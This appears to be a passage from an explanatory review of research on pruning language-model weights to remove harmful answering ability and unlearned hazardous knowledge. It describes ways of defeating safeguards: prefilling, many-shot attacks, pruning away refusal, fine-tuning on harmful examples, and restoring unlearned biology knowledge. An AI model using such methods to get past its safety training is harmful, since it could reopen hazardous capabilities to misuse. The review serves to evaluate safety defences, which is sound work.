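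The table compares two collections of requests. The AdvBench requests were not used to choose the weights, but they came from the same collection as the requests that were. The held-out requests came from a separate collection, HEx-PHI.

| Model | AdvBench, before pruning | AdvBench, after | Held-out, before | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
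| Qwen 32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The AdvBench results after pruning are the best Orgad and colleagues found while keeping the drop on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, to five percentage points or less. The held-out scores before pruning come from models with refusals disabled but no prefilling. Prefilling makes little difference for Llama, which scored 0.67 with it.

Pruning lowered the AdvBench scores by 82% to 95%. On the held-out requests, it lowered scores by about half for Llama, 80% for the smaller Qwen model and only 30% for the larger one. The settings differ somewhat between the two tests, but Llama and the larger Qwen model clearly retained much of their harmful ability.

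The 32-billion-weight Qwen model's result also complicates the paper's claim that harmful generation becomes easier to separate as models grow. In tests with prefilling alone, the researchers could not separate it in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and could do so only with major drawbacks in one with 7 billion. They had the most success at 14 and 32 billion. With refusals disabled, though, the 32-billion-weight model kept much more harmful ability on held-out requests than the 14-billion-weight one. The researchers caution against reading much into such differences because they did not search for the best settings for each model.

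Pruning was more effective when the models could still refuse. With prefilling alone, it lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the smaller Qwen model's from 0.17 to nearly zero. It also gave some protection against the harmless fine-tuning discussed in the previous section. After training on ordinary instructions, the pruned Llama model scored 0.04 and the unpruned one 0.30. The difference was smaller for the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without.

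Llama did worse against many-shot attacks, which fill the prompt with examples of harmful exchanges. With 256 examples, pruning lowered its score from 0.43 to 0.24. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original.

The pruned models answered many harmful requests with repetitive loops or strings of a single letter, while their answers to trivia questions stayed coherent. As with RMU, this nonsense is weak evidence that all knowledge of the topic is gone from the model.

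### Small, but not in one place

Orgad and colleagues ran two controls to check that the choice of weights mattered. They first deleted random weights, taking the same number from each part of the model as in the original set and matching the sizes of the weights. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This control is easy to pass, because deleting a few tens of thousands of random weights from a model this large should have almost no effect.

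In the second, more demanding control, the researchers protected the top-ranked weights and deleted the same number of weights ranked just below them. This also made the models less harmful, but not by as much as deleting the top-ranked weights, especially with refusals disabled. It also damaged Llama's instruction following more. In the Qwen models, it did less general damage but reduced harmful answers much less.

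The ranking identifies the more important weights, but no sharp boundary separates them from the rest. Some of the harmful ability that survived in the held-out tests may depend on lower-ranked weights.

The selected weights are also spread across many layers. For refusal, deleting the chosen weights in five to seven consecutive blocks (11% to 16% of each model) worked as well as deleting them throughout the model. For harmful answers, no range that short was enough. In Llama, it took half the blocks, and in the Qwen models even the best half did not produce the full effect.

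The pruned weights seem to help the model answer many kinds of harmful request. The researchers chose weights using one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned models on another, such as hate speech, after removing requests that belonged to both. Pruning reduced harmfulness for every combination of categories. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the main experiment, because choosing weights by their average score within one category can't favour those that are also used for another.

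The mechanism doesn't account for every kind of bad behaviour. For example, fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can lead it to give harmful answers to harmless questions on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights used to answer harmful requests reduced this only occasionally. Pruning weights identified using the bad advice worked much better, and often also reduced misalignment from training on other kinds of bad advice.

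### What else the models lost

Benchmark accuracy fell modestly. Llama dropped from 68% to 64% on TriviaQA and from 63% to 58% on a set of standard tasks. The smaller Qwen model lost four points on each.

Losses were larger than these averages on questions close to the forbidden subjects. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about finance, a subject in which models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2% of them before pruning and 70% after. The two Qwen models still answered most of the questions after pruning, but the smaller one began 73% of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46%, which neither had done before.

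The paper argues that pruned models can still recognise and explain harm. The pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers used prefilling again to test this. Pruning reduced the quality of the explanations from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 for Llama, and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Llama still identified every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Much of the understanding survived, but the paper's description of it as "largely intact" is generous.

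### Refusing and answering can fail separately

Orgad and colleagues also pruned refusal, which let them test whether it depends on the same weights as harmful answers. The table includes results for refusal pruning with the 2024 method.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Original | 85% | 0.55 |
| Llama 8B | Harmful answers pruned | 99% | 0.04 |
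| Llama 8B | Refusal pruned | 11% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 14B | Original | 100% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 14B | Harmful answers pruned | 100% | 0.00 |
| Qwen 14B | Refusal pruned | 19% | 0.64 |

The original models and the models with harmful answers pruned were tested with prefilling, which makes harmful answers more likely. The models without refusal did not need it. The difference in harmfulness between the two kinds of pruned model is therefore, if anything, larger than the difference in their scores.

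Deleting one set of weights leaves a model that refuses but can barely produce harmful answers, while deleting another set, which hardly overlaps with the first, leaves a model that produces them but rarely refuses. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If one injury damages speech but not comprehension, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably rely on partly separate parts of the brain.

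This fits the view that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful answers, because the models could produce them as soon as refusal failed, without any training on harmful material. However, refusal is less separate from other kinds of understanding. When the researchers removed it from the smaller Qwen model with the 2024 method, the model labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 99%. When asked what was wrong with a request to pirate software, it answered that "pirate software" could mean software for games about pirates.

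### How later training made deletion easier

If safety training only teaches a model to refuse and leaves the underlying ability unchanged, it shouldn't affect how easily pruning can delete that ability. Orgad and colleagues tested this with OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering the TriviaQA score by no more than ten percentage points.

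| Training stage | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47% | – |
| Midtraining | 55% | – |
| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning mainly made the model refuse more. This made harmful ability seem easy to remove, but most of the benefit disappeared once refusals were disabled. After DPO, pruning reduced harmful answers even with refusals disabled.

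Before any pruning, the three later versions scored between 0.60 and 0.64 for harmfulness with refusals disabled, so DPO had not removed the ability to give harmful answers. It seems to have made this ability depend more on weights that were not needed for ordinary answers.

Ten points is a large loss for a model that starts at about 44% accuracy, because it is almost a quarter of the total. With a limit of five points, the reductions with refusals disabled were 39%, 83% and 73%. The jump at DPO remains, but the final stage looks worse. OLMo-3 also represents only one sequence of training stages, and the researchers acknowledge that a controlled experiment would be needed to show whether DPO itself caused the change.

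Results from other models give the idea some support. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusals disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 40% at the ten-point limit. Pruning with prefilling worked well on the pretrained Qwen models, an apparent exception, but these models already refused many harmful requests, perhaps because their pretraining data included examples of refusals.

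### Knowledge that outlasts its route to the output

To test whether pruning had erased the underlying knowledge, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. This partly restored the models' harmful answers to the held-out requests. Thirty examples can't supply the details needed to answer many different requests, so the models must have retained much of that knowledge after pruning.

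The recovery was incomplete. A language model rated how useful each continuation would be to someone with bad intentions. Unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while the pruned models received many more ratings between 1 and 4. StrongREJECT scores tended not to reflect this difference. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the unpruned Llama model listed the tool's features and scored 0.95, while the pruned one gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description and still scored 0.81.

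A variation on the toy model shows how an answer can disappear while the knowledge stays. Suppose the knowledge path has two weights in a row, one of 3 that stores the fact and one of 1 that passes it on. The correct answer scores $3\times1=3$, and the best wrong answer still scores 0.5.

| Change | Storing weight | Passing weight | Score of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 3 |
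| Delete the passing weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain slightly | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

After the deletion, the model gives the wrong answer, just as it would if the fact were gone. No further deletion can bring the right one back, because nothing is blocking it. But training only has to raise the passing weight to 0.2, and the stored 3 speeds this up because the gradient on the passing weight is proportional to it. In the definitions used here, this is still suppression, caused by a missing connection instead of an added block. (The real models would need many such connections, since the deleted weights are spread over so many layers.)

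A pruning test like the one that exposed hidden biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B could therefore miss knowledge suppressed this way, and retraining is more likely to reveal it.

### Facts are harder to cut out

Orgad and colleagues also tried to prune factual knowledge. They used the same signed scores and set difference, but chose the weights from answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In all three models, harmfulness and factual accuracy fell roughly in proportion, whereas pruning weights chosen from harmful answers had preserved most of the accuracy. They conclude that harmful generation is unusually separate from other abilities in these models.

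The comparison is somewhat uneven, because harmful answers need facts to score well on StrongREJECT, so a model that has lost general knowledge should score lower there too. Pruning trivia also targets knowledge about almost everything, while most unlearning targets a narrow subject. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove facts by deleting a small set of weights.

Earlier attempts to delete particular skills had also met this problem. In March 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which deletes whole neurons. For each neuron $n$, the score is

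$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\text{importance on the forget set}}{\text{importance on the retain set}+\epsilon},$$

where importance is usually the average size of the neuron's output and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average output of 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6, so the method deletes it before one with averages of 2 and 1, which scores about 2. Like the Wanda score, this measures how active a part of the model is, without showing whether it helps or hinders the right answer.

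Pochinkov and Schoots tested the method mainly on programming. They deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of a model can take over from a deleted one. In OPT-6.7B, a model with nearly seven billion weights, reducing accuracy at predicting code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%.

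Pruning separated some pairs of skills more easily than others. In image classifiers, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising other things. In language models, code was easier to separate from general text than Python was from other programming languages. This suggests that it would be hard to remove hazardous biology knowledge without damaging related knowledge of ordinary biology.

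### Concepts that came back with retraining

Two months earlier, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) had studied what happens when a pruned model is trained again, in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, and deleted the top half.

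The table shows overall performance on the naming task as an F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and deletion | Before | After pruning | Two epochs of retraining | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
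| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. Before pruning, the final layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, but after retraining an earlier layer did. Some of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well.

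The DistilGPT2 results fit less well. Deleting the supposed place-name neurons barely lowered performance, while deleting random neurons did much more damage. The targeted neurons were evidently less important to the task than a random half of the network, though Lo and colleagues still describe them as important features.

The recovery also doesn't show that the concept survived the pruning. The retraining used the original task, with place names labelled, so it could have taught the concept again. The models originally needed only three epochs to learn the task, which makes a recovery in two less surprising. The experiment does show that deleting the neurons a model currently uses for a concept doesn't stop it from using others later.

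### Restoring part of what pruning deleted

*Roots Beneath the Cut* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a concept pruned from an image generator can return without retraining. The researchers started with 12 copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates images from text. An existing unlearning method had pruned each copy to erase a different kind of object, such as churches or school buses. The researchers then restored approximate values for some of the deleted weights, without using new images or the original values.

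A separate image classifier checked whether each picture showed the requested object. Its average accuracy on the erased objects was 93% for the original generator, 8% after pruning and 54% after the partial restoration, which therefore recovered 54% of the lost accuracy. After restoration, accuracy ranged from 26% for French horns to 80% for starfish, although starfish were already at 32% after pruning.

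Pruning had also lowered accuracy from 93% to 80% on objects that the generator was supposed to keep, and the restoration raised it to 91%. The deleted weights had therefore served other concepts too, so weights can be important to a concept without being specific to it.

Zhang and colleagues erased one concept at a time and assumed full access to the pruned model's weights. They tested image generators, so their result may not carry over to facts in language models. But the restoration used only the pruned model, so the remaining weights must have held enough information to make up for part of what pruning deleted.

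## What a small set of weights can and cannot prove

Restoring knowledge by changing a few weights doesn't prove that the knowledge was only lightly suppressed. The experiments measure "few" in different units, and the size of an edit doesn't show how much knowledge survived.

### What counts as small

Editing 3% of the weights in a seven-billion-weight model changes 210 million weights. Orgad and colleagues deleted only about 40,000 weights to reduce harmful answers, which is about 0.0005% of an eight-billion-weight model. The first edit is thousands of times larger than the second, although both sound tiny as percentages.

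The rank of a change is a separate measure from the number of weights it alters. A rank-100 change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has only 2.4% of the maximum rank, but it can alter all 16.8 million weights. It can be stored as 100 columns and 100 rows of 4,096 numbers each, which is 819,200 numbers, or 4.9% as many as in the full matrix.

| Edit | Share | Weights changed | New values supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
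| Pruning refusal in Llama 2 7B | 2.4% of weights | over 150 million | none, only zeros |
| Pruning Zephyr-7B after RMU | 0.9% of weights | about 65 million | none, only zeros |
| Pruning harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0005% of weights | about 40,000 | none, only zeros |
| Rank-6 edit to Llama 2 7B | 0.15% of ranks | almost all | about 15 million |
| Rank-128 adapter on Zephyr-7B | 3% of ranks in most matrices | almost all | about 335 million |

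None of these figures measures how superficial the suppression was. In the toy model, deleting a single unit removes the block whether the knowledge behind it is intact or mostly gone. The share of the lost score that is recovered is a better guide to how much of the knowledge survived.

The size of a successful edit also depends on the method used to find it. For refusal, choosing weights by a signed score took about 2,600 times fewer deletions than choosing them by an unsigned one. A reported percentage is therefore an upper limit on the smallest set that would work. The percentage may also be small because unlearning changed few weights. RMU trains three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so reversing it exactly would mean changing less than a tenth of the model's weights.

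### A necessary part is not the whole mechanism

Suppose a model suppresses an answer using three units in sequence. The first detects the topic, the second passes the signal on, and the third lowers the correct answer's score. Deleting any one of them stops the suppression, so three researchers could each find a different "critical" unit without finding the whole mechanism. A longer chain can be broken in more places, so a complex suppression mechanism could be easier to disable than a simple one.

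Refusal in Llama 2 depended on a small set of weights, but freezing those weights in experiments didn't preserve it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap between locating a fact and changing it. They studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. To locate a fact, they added noise to the model's representation of the fact's subject. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied activations from an undisturbed run into a few neighbouring layers at a time. Layers where this restored more of the lost probability presumably carried more of the fact.

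The study edited facts with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The edits did not work best in the layers that the first test picked out, as they should have if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the first test's location results and the edits' success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the location results raised this only to 94.8%.

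ROME's scores varied little, averaging above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% may reflect the lower score at that one layer. The high scores elsewhere make the result more relevant here, because they mean a rank-one change at almost any layer could override a fact. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts with several editing methods, and location never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

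A low-rank edit that changes an answer doesn't show where the model stored that answer or where something was blocking it. ROME also installs false facts, which can't have been suppressed knowledge. A rank-one change is evidently enough to add a fact, so low rank doesn't guarantee that an edit only uncovers knowledge the model already had.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that comparing the chosen location with random ones can fail as a safeguard. They tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, the 16 heads chosen by probes did far better than random heads. But when they trained the best rank-one edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. Both matched the result of training the output matrices of all the attention layers. They also tried 24 random heads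 one at a time, and five worked just as well.

Pruning is less prone to this problem because it can't tune the new values. When Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, it had no effect. The problem is more serious for trained adapters, which can probably produce the same behaviour when placed in many parts of the model.

### How much a choice of deletions can carry

Łucki and colleagues write that all their methods except fine-tuning "can only access knowledge that was preserved in model weights after unlearning". That includes pruning, but the list of weights to prune is itself information, and they used the forget set to make it.

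The number of possible lists sets a limit on how much information one can carry. Choosing a share $p$ of $n$ weights can encode at most about

$$n\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}.$$

A list specifying which 0.9% of seven billion weights were chosen can hold about 0.5 billion bits, or 65 megabytes. The answer key to WMDP-Bio takes about 2,500 bits, so the list could in principle hold it 200,000 times over.

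Research on untrained networks shows that choosing which weights to delete can itself add knowledge to a network. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) took networks with random weights and only chose which weights to set to zero. With a well-chosen set, a network recognised handwritten digits far better than chance, while random deletions left its accuracy at 10%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports matching the performance of a fully trained network this way. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, the choice of weights made a random 50-layer network as accurate as a smaller trained one, according to *Slot Machines* (2021). The random weights contained no knowledge of the images, so all of it must have come from the choice of deletions.

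That doesn't mean pruning taught Zephyr-7B any biology. The half-billion bits are what someone could encode if they were completely free to choose which weights to prune. SNIP applies one fixed formula to every weight and doesn't repeatedly adjust the selection to improve the answers. Dang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of thresholds, and choosing among them adds fewer than five bits.

The list also can't contain more new information than the data used to make it. This limit is less reassuring, because the forget set includes papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The best evidence against a leak is still that Dang and colleagues recovered biology accuracy using scores computed on cybersecurity text.

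Making few deletions helps here because it leaves less room for new information. Choosing 40,000 weights from eight billion can encode at most about 760,000 bits, which is still far more than an answer key needs. The letter-counting models are a much stronger case. If one has about 10,000 neurons, choosing 15 of them can encode at most about 160 bits, too few to store the counts for thousands of new strings.

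Retraining can teach a model new knowledge as well as uncover knowledge it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model absorbs during training. It takes the number of bits needed to encode the training data while the model is still learning from them and subtracts the number needed once training is over. The difference estimates how much predictive information has moved from the data into the weights. So far, the evidence that this measure can distinguish teaching from uncovering comes mainly from toy models.

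### A model that never learned the material

The most direct way to test whether a small weight change recovered hidden knowledge is to apply the same procedure to a model that never learned the material. If that model's score rises just as much, the rise is not evidence of hidden knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies this reasoning to fine-tuning on harmless text, which should not produce the unlearned content in a model retrained without it.

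Models that never learned a subject are rare because someone has to train them from scratch on carefully filtered text. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier substitute: questions about invented authors, whose answers no model can have learned. These questions show what happens inside a model when it lacks an answer, but not how pruning would affect a model that never learned biology.

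O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Deep Ignorance*. Each has 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, they removed every document that contained at least two of about 6,000 terms linked to hazardous biology, which came to 8% to 9% of the documents.

The filtered model scored 39.9% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered one. A model that has learned little or none of the material therefore scores about 40%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the reason is that the answer options can reveal which one is correct. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and on 405 of the 1,273 questions, three larger models all chose the correct answer when shown only the options. On the other 868 questions, the filtered model scored 34.7% and the unfiltered one 43.2%.

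RMU, NPO and DPO had all pushed Zephyr-7B's score below 30%, lower than that of a model with almost no exposure to the subject, so part of any recovery could be the return of ordinary guessing skills. The last column below counts only recovery above a floor of 40%.

| Method | Score after pruning | Recovery from the unlearned score | Recovery above a 40% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.0% | 70% | 57% |
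| NPO | 40.4% | 31% | 2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 62% | 43% |

These corrected figures are only illustrations, because the floor comes from different and weaker models. A version of Zephyr-7B that had never learned the material might guess better or worse. Still, most of the RMU result survives the correction, while the NPO result almost disappears. (A score below the floor is also informative in itself, since a model that was merely ignorant should do better.)

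O'Brien and colleagues found one apparent recovery that was probably false. They tuned a perturbation to the models' activations on 32 questions and tested it on others. It was "surprisingly effective" at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

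Harmless retraining passed the same check, since training on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. These results support the view that harmless retraining uncovers knowledge, though the check used Wikipedia text rather than the general biology papers that worked so well on Zephyr-7B.

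O'Brien and colleagues did not test pruning, but they released their models, so other researchers could apply RMU to both the filtered and unfiltered models and then prune both in the same way. If the filtered model rose to about 40% and the unfiltered one to about 53%, the 13-point gap would be good evidence that pruning had uncovered hazardous knowledge. If both rose only to about 40%, pruning would only have repaired the models' ability to guess.

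Such a comparison would also identify recoveries that come from general repair of a damaged model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had badly damaged Zephyr-7B. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 16.5 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%.

Comparisons of unlearned image models with retrained ones have had mixed results. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), classifiers unlearned with two of the methods relearned the forgotten class from five examples sooner than retrained classifiers did. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits but more on photographs of celebrities.

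### Why relearning speed can mislead

The speed of retraining is hard to interpret even with a never-trained model for comparison. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed the speed without changing what the models did. An attention layer multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves the layer's output the same but changes the gradients that guide further training.

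They applied this rescaling to O'Brien and colleagues' models and retrained them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With helpful scaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one, and the wrong scaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the unscaled filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to retraining, which seems too strong for this evidence. The main comparison gives helpful scaling only to the filtered model, which still scored six points lower on held-out questions. That gap is also uncertain, because each model had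 only three runs, with standard deviations of two to five points.

They also describe a model that learns the right answers in a single step, even though its output initially contains no information about them. Its last layer ignores the input, but the earlier layers still compute useful features. Fast relearning can therefore come from good general features instead of hidden answers.

Pruning with SNIP scores avoids the scaling problem. If a query weight becomes eight times larger, its gradient becomes eight times smaller, so their product stays the same. Deleting the weight also has the same effect as before.

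### When a retrained model seems to remember

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found that even image classifiers retrained without the forgotten data can appear to retain knowledge of it.

They took a vision model pretrained on a large general image collection and fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to one class, which was birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another. One of the 12 was retraining, which meant fine-tuning the original pretrained model on only the other nine classes.

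To look for surviving knowledge, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into simpler features. They picked 20 features linked to birds and 40 linked to gas pumps. While the unlearned model looked at a picture, they replaced its value for each feature with

$$\hat h = h_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{unlearned}}),$$

where $h_{\text{original}}$ is the original model's value for the same picture. They treated a return of the correct answers as a sign of suppression. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after they did this in layers 8, 9 and 10. Before it, accuracy was below 2% in every case.

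| Method | Birds | Gas pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 96%, 100%, 99% | 43%, 85%, 99% |
| L1-Sparse | 98%, 99%, 99% | 85%, 91%, 97% |
| SSD | 2%, 26%, 48% | 14%, 22%, 39% |
| EU-K | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's scores to its pretraining, which had already given it features for recognising such objects. If they are right, the model had relevant knowledge, but not from the data it was meant to forget. The same could be true of a language model that has learned only general biology.

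The test itself may also have supplied the answer, because it uses feature values from the original model, which can recognise birds. With $\alpha$ set to 10, it also overshoots those values. If a feature is 0 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, the formula gives 20. A signal this strong could push the model towards "bird" even if it had kept no knowledge of birds. Repeating the test with $\alpha=1$ would help to separate these explanations, although this would still import values from the original model.

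High restoration alone doesn't show that an unlearning method failed. On birds, L1-Sparse did no worse than retraining, so its 99% restoration is not evidence that it kept anything extra. Its 85% for gas pumps in layer 8 is more suspicious, because retraining reached 43%.

### When nothing comes back

EU-K, which resets some of the model's layers, scored zero everywhere, so this test failed to restore the class. Jang and colleagues call this effective deletion, but the old features might remain in the model, with the new layers unable to use them. A different test might then restore the class.

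The same limit applies to pruning. One successful edit can show that knowledge survived, but showing that it is gone would mean ruling out every possible edit. Researchers try a few dozen combinations of thresholds, while the number of possible deletions has more than a hundred million digits. Retraining can also restore accuracy that pruning misses, as it did with the NPO version of Zephyr-7B. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attack could recover.

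Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, show that a model can pass a set of tests when its knowledge is only hidden. They taught small language models invented facts and trained matching models that never saw those facts, in 45 combinations of model and training run. They then hid the facts by subtracting 10 from the scores of the answers meant to be forgotten, without removing anything. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based only on outputs.

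Yang and Yeung also screened 820 attempts at genuine unlearning by comparing the forgotten facts with similar facts that the models had never learned. Of these attempts, 322 passed, but only 28% of those were close enough to count as equivalent to never having learned the facts. They therefore take a pass to mean only that a model is "not demonstrably retaining" the facts.

Searching harder doesn't fully solve the problem, because a powerful enough search can create the result it is meant to detect. The experiments on random networks found useful sets of deletions even though those networks had learned nothing. A fair test would therefore fix the search method and its budget in advance, and give the unlearned model and the never-trained one the same number of attempts.
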